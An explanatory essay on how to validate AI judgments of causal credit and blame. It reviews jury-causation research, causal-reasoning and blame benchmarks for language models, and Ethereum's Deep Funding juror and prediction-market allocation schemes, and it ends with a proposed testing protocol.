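Evidence can show what effects a rule for dividing credit has, such as whether programmers stop writing backups when backups earn no credit, and surveys can show which rules people accept. But no experiment can show that a contributor should get a sixth of the credit rather than a third, because someone who cares more about rewarding effort than about encouraging backups could agree with all of those findings and still choose another rule.

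Most published tests don't keep these questions apart. They compare the AI's verdict with a verdict that people gave.

### What people mean by "because of"

The US Supreme Court has held in several recent cases that phrases such as "because of" and "results from" ordinarily refer to but-for causes. Macleod (2019), in *Ordinary Causation*, tested this claim on a nationally representative sample of nearly 1,500 people eligible for jury service. Each read a short story based on one of the court's cases. In one story, an employer had two reasons for firing an employee, one of which was the employee's age, and participants were asked whether the firing was "because of" age.

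The stories came in four versions, which participants received at random. The cases on the right come from earlier sections and have the same structure.

| The improper reason was | Comparable case |
| --- | --- |
| necessary and sufficient | a single campfire that burns down the lodge |
| necessary but not sufficient | A's finding, which does nothing without a patch |
| sufficient but not necessary | Rosaria's fire, when Vincenzo's would have destroyed the lodge anyway |
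| neither | Able's push, when any two of the three pushes were enough |

The but-for test counts only the first two as causes. According to Marcia McCormick's review of the study in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a sizeable majority of participants saw causation even in the last version. Their answers depended much more on whether the reason was sufficient than on whether it was necessary. People in the minority were just as confident as the majority that theirs was the only right reading, so a person's certainty is a poor guide to what others think.

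This study is good evidence that an AI should not rely on the but-for test when a user asks whether most Americans would say an employee lost her job "because of" her age. It can't show whether an AI divides credit into the right shares, because participants answered yes or no. Their answers also changed with small differences in the causal wording, so an AI might match the public on one phrase and not on another.

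### Stories with a majority answer

*Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) introduces HCR-Bench, a larger test for language models. It has 1,093 short stories, each with a question such as "Did X cause Y?" and a yes or no label.

In one story, Janet's job is to oil the machines in a factory. Kate works in human resources, but she knows how to oil them too. Janet forgets one machine, Kate notices and does nothing, and the machine breaks down. The question is whether the machine broke down because Kate did not oil it, and the labeled answer is yes.

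The benchmark's labels derive from psychology experiments. Zhang and colleagues started from 187 stories in an older benchmark, kept 133, and made 30 more by asking about a different event in the same story. They then had GPT-4o rewrite 155 of these 163 stories six times each, changing the setting but keeping the logic and the label. These 930 rewrites make up 85% of the benchmark's 1,093 stories, and none of them was itself used in an experiment. A manual check of 310 rewritten stories found only two that lacked necessary information.

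The table shows how often several models matched the labels, first when asked a plain question and then when using a method called HCR-Reasoner. In this method, the model lists the events and judges whether each was necessary, sufficient, a cause under the Halpern–Pearl definition, a breach of a norm, or intentional. Fixed rules then turn those judgments into an answer.

| Model | Plain question | With HCR-Reasoner |
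| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4 | 63.8% | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.9% | 67.5% |

Always answering yes would score 53.8%. Four people who tried 100 of the stories averaged 65.75%. These models are now old, and current ones may well do better.

HCR-Reasoner's gains come partly from how the rewritten stories were checked. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the method's own rules produce the right label from each story's annotations, so the rules would not fail on any of these stories if the model filled in the annotations correctly. GPT-4, which had the highest score, also seemed to make little use of whether an event was a Halpern–Pearl cause. It may therefore have reached many of its answers by a shortcut.

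People did badly on this test of human judgment because a label records only the majority's answer, so a story that split people 51 to 49 counts the same as one on which they all agreed. If 60% of people say yes to a story, the average person matches its label 60% of the time. People averaged 69.6% on the older benchmark, as we would expect if the typical majority was about 70 to 30. A model that beats this average is better than most individuals at predicting the majority, but it may be no better at finding causes. A more informative test would compare the model's probability of "yes" with the proportion of people who said it.

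### Degrees of responsibility and blame

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark of 7,639 questions in English and Chinese about how far someone in a story is responsible, or to blame, for a bad outcome. The possible answers are high, medium, low and no. About five-eighths of the questions use scenarios modelled on those in psychology research, and the rest use rewritten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

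In one scenario, a general orders an artillery strike during an exercise and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The platoon leader and the soldier who carries out the strike know that workers are cleaning inside building A, but the general does not. The platoon leader chooses A, and the workers are hurt. If any of the three had acted differently, nobody would have been hurt, so the Shapley value gives each of them a third. Most people would blame the general least, so the benchmark is closer to Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame than to any measure of causal share.

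Two psychology experts labelled 8,800 questions independently. They gave the same answer to 86.8% of them, and Yu and colleagues dropped the rest, including 17% of the questions based on Reddit posts. This makes the labels more reliable, but without the disputed questions the benchmark can't show whether a model recognises that reasonable people would disagree.

Of the 32 models tested, Grok-4.3 came closest to the experts, matching 58.0% of their labels on average across responsibility, blame and four styles of prompt. Always answering "high" would have matched about 37%. When several people in a story shared the blame or responsibility, Grok-4.3's ranking of them correlated with the experts' at 0.627, where 1 is a perfect match. Most models matched the experts' exact level more often for responsibility but ranked people better for blame. Yu and colleagues suggest that models can tell who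 is more to blame without assigning the same level as the experts. That would not be enough for dividing compensation, because the amounts depend on the levels.

They also examined the internal states of five small models. A simple classifier could often detect from these states whether a person in the story had acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent the harm, with close to 90% accuracy in the better models. When the researchers strengthened the signal for intention or duty in these states, the models assigned more responsibility and blame, and when they weakened it, the models assigned less. Models should behave this way when asked about blame, but intentions and duties might also affect their answers when they are asked for a purely causal share.

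### Why agreement with people is weak evidence

People's causal judgments depend on more than what would have happened otherwise. Zhang and colleagues summarise research showing that people are more likely to call something a cause if it broke a rule or was unusual, if the person acted deliberately and could foresee the result, or if it was an action rather than a failure to act. People also tend to choose later events over earlier ones, unless the earlier event determined what followed.

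Suppose two employees log in to a server at the same moment and crash it, and only one of them had permission to log in. The server would not have crashed if either had stayed away, so every method that uses only v gives them equal credit. Many people would say that the one without permission caused the crash. An AI that agrees with them has predicted their judgment correctly, but it would mislead an engineer who wants to prevent the next crash, since limiting either employee's access would have prevented this one.

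HCR-Reasoner's rules count Kate's inaction as a cause because she saw the problem and chose not to act. If she had walked past without noticing it, the machine would have broken down in the same way, but the rules might not have counted her inaction as a cause.

Agreement with people is the right test for some purposes. A lawyer, for example, may want to know how a jury will see a case. *Proximate Cause Explained*, by Knobe and Shapiro, uses experiments on ordinary causal judgment to interpret the case law on how far liability extends. For such purposes, an AI should say that it is predicting opinion, because agreement with people doesn't support presenting the same figure as a finding about what made the difference.

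### Deep Funding and its jurors

Deep Funding has tried to check AI judgments of credit against people's when paying open-source software projects that support Ethereum, a blockchain platform. There are thousands of projects, counting the software that each one depends on, which is too many for a panel to compare. Models therefore propose a weight for every project, and human jurors judge a sample. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed the idea.

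Jurors see two projects at a time and say which has been more valuable and by what factor. A volunteer who writes as kronosapiens analysed the first 611 of these judgments, which 51 jurors made between December 2024 and March 2025.

| Projects compared | Jurors | Judgments | Pairs that exactly two jurors judged | Same choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethereum's main components, which are fairly similar | 30 | 402 | 60 | 63% |
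| Software those components depend on, which is more diverse | 21 | 209 | 28 | 89% |

Jurors choosing at random would agree half the time. With so few pairs, the 95% range is about 51% to 74% for the first figure and about 73% to 96% for the second. Jurors would agree 63% of the time if each independently picked the general favourite about three times in four. Jurors thus agree on easy comparisons and often disagree on close ones, and many comparisons among the main components are close.

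kronosapiens also concludes that thinking for longer did not improve the decisions, and recommends asking for more and faster ones. The data do show that jurors who took longer mostly gave similar answers. They can't show whether those answers were better, because nobody knows what the right ones were.

Jurors may also give factors that are too large. Allan Niemerg, who built a new app for the jurors, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that the median factor they gave was 5, while the weights that best fit all the comparisons implied a median of only 1.8. He concludes that jurors exaggerate differences about threefold, but some of the gap may come from disagreement. If one juror says that X is worth five times Y and another says the reverse, the best compromise is to weight X and Y equally, even if neither juror exaggerated. A single answer could also have a large effect. One juror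 rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as a development tool called Remix, and when combined with the other data, that comparison left Solidity with about a quarter of all the funding.

A larger trial in late 2025 used about 700 comparisons of 45 projects. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, a status report by the organisers, describes two uses of the data. In a contest with 30 entries, the organisers scored models on how well they predicted the jurors' comparisons, then used the winning model's weights to divide the money. In a prediction market, traders and model builders bet more than $10,000 on their forecasts. Of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three made a small loss.

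Gasquez explains in *Deep Funding* that the organisers judged entrants on comparisons they had held back. This is a sound test of whether a model predicts jurors' judgments. But one entrant in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* used no information about the software and gave each project the strength that best fitted the public comparisons. Such a model can score well without containing any information about what would happen to Ethereum if a project disappeared.

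### A market in jurors' opinions

The next round, part of the 24th round of grants from the funding organisation Gitcoin, set aside $350,000 for 98 projects and the software they depend on. Models were also used to choose contributors. The trial's winning model picked 80 of 201 new candidates, and the organisers kept 53 of them. A prediction market then sets the weights. If a project's weight is 10% and its "originality" is 80%, it keeps $28,000 of its $35,000, and the other $7,000 goes to the software it uses.

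In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta accept that a project's true weight w "cannot be measured in practice". The jury's estimate has an expected value of w + b, where b is the jurors' bias. A trader who knows the bias will trade until the price reaches w + b. *Deep Funding* argues that if traders don't know who the jurors will be, they can't predict b, and the price will move towards w.

That works for biases that differ from one jury to the next, but not for those that most jurors share, such as a preference for well-known projects. A trader can learn about shared biases from earlier jurors' public answers and from public essays about their habits, and can then allow for them without knowing any names.

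The market makes it costly for a project to overstate its own share. Suppose a jury would put the originality of the project with $35,000 at 80%. Traders can buy UP tokens, which pay the share the jury decides on (here 80 cents), or DOWN tokens, which pay the rest of the dollar (20 cents). If the project keeps buying UP until the price reaches $1, it loses up to 20 cents on each token. Anyone who bought DOWN for less than 20 cents profits at its expense.

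Whether this deters the project depends on how many tokens it must buy. If the inflated price stood, the project would receive an additional $7,000. If the price rose steadily from 80 cents to $1 as it bought, it would lose an average of 10 cents a token, so it would profit unless it had to buy more than 70,000 tokens. In a busy market it might need far more, but at the time of the organisers' report, traders had exchanged only $1,500. As a second safeguard, Gitcoin allows an evaluator's judgment to replace the market's weight if there are signs of manipulation.

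Neither safeguard helps when the jury is wrong. A project that persuades jurors it is indispensable loses nothing in the market, because the tokens pay out according to what the jurors say. The jury was also small. The organisers had collected about 500 evaluations from 50 people, and a committee of three decides which of them count. Two members belong to a guild whose projects are competing for the money.

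### Learning the jury's answers

The jurors don't judge independently of the models either. In the new app they see an AI's choice beside each comparison, with a factor and an explanation. When the maintainers of a project divide credit among the software it depends on, the app fills in an AI's weights beforehand. According to *Lessons from Building Verdict*, they typically correct four to seven entries in a list that can have 70. Starting from the AI's weights makes the task manageable, and maintainers found that the AI nearly always identified the most important items. But the AI and the maintainers will then agree partly because the maintainers left many of its weights unchanged.

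In the 2026 contest to predict the jurors' weights, Anas, in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, used the AI's weights as the best starting point, reasoning that most jurors probably edit only a few values. In another entry, a model with 45 inputs got 60% of its predictive power from the AI's ranking of the items.

The contest covered 83 projects, but the public leaderboard scored entries on only three. About a week before the deadline, the organisers published the jury's weights for those three. Anas copied them into the entry and used them to tune predictions for the other 80 projects. James, who had led the leaderboard before the release, pointed out that anyone could now get a perfect score.

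The write-ups give enough detail to compare public scores with performance on a project that a model had not seen. The leaderboard score is the sum of the errors in a project's weights, averaged over the three projects, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst score.

| Entry | Public score | Error on a project left out of the fitting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ash's model of how each project uses its dependencies | 0.36 | 0.38 |
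| Ash's later entry, with prompts written after studying the answers | 0.075 | not reported |
| A decision-tree model trained on the published weights | 0.0175 | about 0.63 |

The last figure converts the entrant's own cross-validation results to the leaderboard's scale. On that scale, the model with by far the best public score in the table did much worse on unseen projects than Ash's first model. The prompts behind Ash's later entry included reasons why certain items mattered, but they also included the jury's answer, that the top three should each get about 0.20. Ash disclosed all of this and said the first model was the most likely to work on other projects.

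None of these entrants broke a rule by using data that the organisers had released, but doing so made the scores less meaningful. In May 2026 the entrants were still waiting for results on the hidden projects, which will be a much better test. The organisers had planned to publish the evaluations, settle the market and set the payments when Gitcoin's next round ended, but they do not appear to have announced final payments yet. Even a good result on the hidden projects would show only that a model can predict these jurors' judgments.

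The jurors' question doesn't specify a baseline or a rule, so two jurors can disagree without either being wrong about the facts. The AI that produced the starting weights had to consider, among other things, what would break if a piece of software disappeared, how hard it would be to replace, and how much work its absence would have caused. In the first case nothing replaces the software, while in the other two developers find or write a substitute. As in the examples with polluters, the answers to these questions can differ greatly, and a single weight doesn't show which question a juror had in mind.

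### A protocol for testing the AI

These studies suggest a way to test an AI before anyone pays or punishes people on its advice. The protocol below is an inference from them, not an established standard.

Validation should start with simulated cases, because the tester can know all the answers. The tester writes a set of structural equations, works out every v(S), and turns the case into the kind of record the AI will later read. The AI returns its own values for v(S), its list of causes and the shares under a named rule, and the tester scores each of these separately. If the AI gets all eight values right for the patch but miscalculates the Shapley shares, a calculator would fix the error. Wrongly believing that C's patch would fail is a more serious error. Some of the cases should share the same v but differ in their history, as when the maintainer merges B's patch and never uses C's.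 The tester also needs to write new cases for every test, because the contest's published answers quickly appeared in the entries.

Real systems are messier than simulations, so the next step is to rerun some real ones. With a team of AI agents, the tester can choose several sets of agents at random and have the AI predict how often each set would succeed before running any of them. A common measure of such predictions is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. Each set needs many runs, because even 20 runs of a set that succeeds about half the time give a success rate with a standard error of 11 percentage points.

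When only a few reruns are practical, the tester should start with the sets that have the most weight in the credit rule. With five contributors, the set of everyone except B has a weight of 1/5 in B's Shapley value, while each set of two others has a weight of 1/30. An error in the value of the first set would therefore distort B's share six times as much as an equal error in the value of one of the smaller sets.

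The tester should also change details that ought to make no difference. When Niemerg tried to simulate jurors with a language model, the simulated jurors tended to pick whichever project came first alphabetically. For the patch, the tester can present the three contributors in all six orders, swap their names, and hide which of them runs on the same model as the judge. If these changes move B's share from 10% to 25%, neither figure deserves much trust. The same test can show whether blame is affecting a causal share. If the tester adds only that C wrote the patch to impress a friend, C's Shapley value should not change.

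An AI that always split the credit equally would pass all of those checks, so the tester also needs checks in which the shares should change. If the tester alters the record so that C's patch fails, C's share should fall to zero. If only A and B act, A's share should drop from 2/3 to 1/2.

Suppose the AI has not run C's patch and puts the chance that it works between 30% and 90%. It can then give a range for each share under several rules.

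| Rule | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value | 55–65% | 20–40% | 5–15% |
| Equal split among NESS causes | 35–45% | 35–45% | 10–30% |
| Leave-one-out, which need not add up to 100% | 100% | 10–70% | 0% |

In the simulated cases, the tester can check whether ranges like these contain the right figure as often as the AI says they will. The owner can also use the table to see which doubts are worth resolving. Running C's patch might take an hour and would replace every range with a single figure. If the patch works, though, the three rules will still give C different shares.

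*GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*, about an earlier Gitcoin round, recommends something similar for grants. Decision makers would receive several proposed allocations and choose the one closest to their preferences, instead of having to accept the average of the jurors' votes. The drawback is that whoever chooses can see who gains from each allocation. The owner could avoid this by agreeing on a rule with A, B and C before the work begins, when none of the programmers knows whose patch will be the spare.
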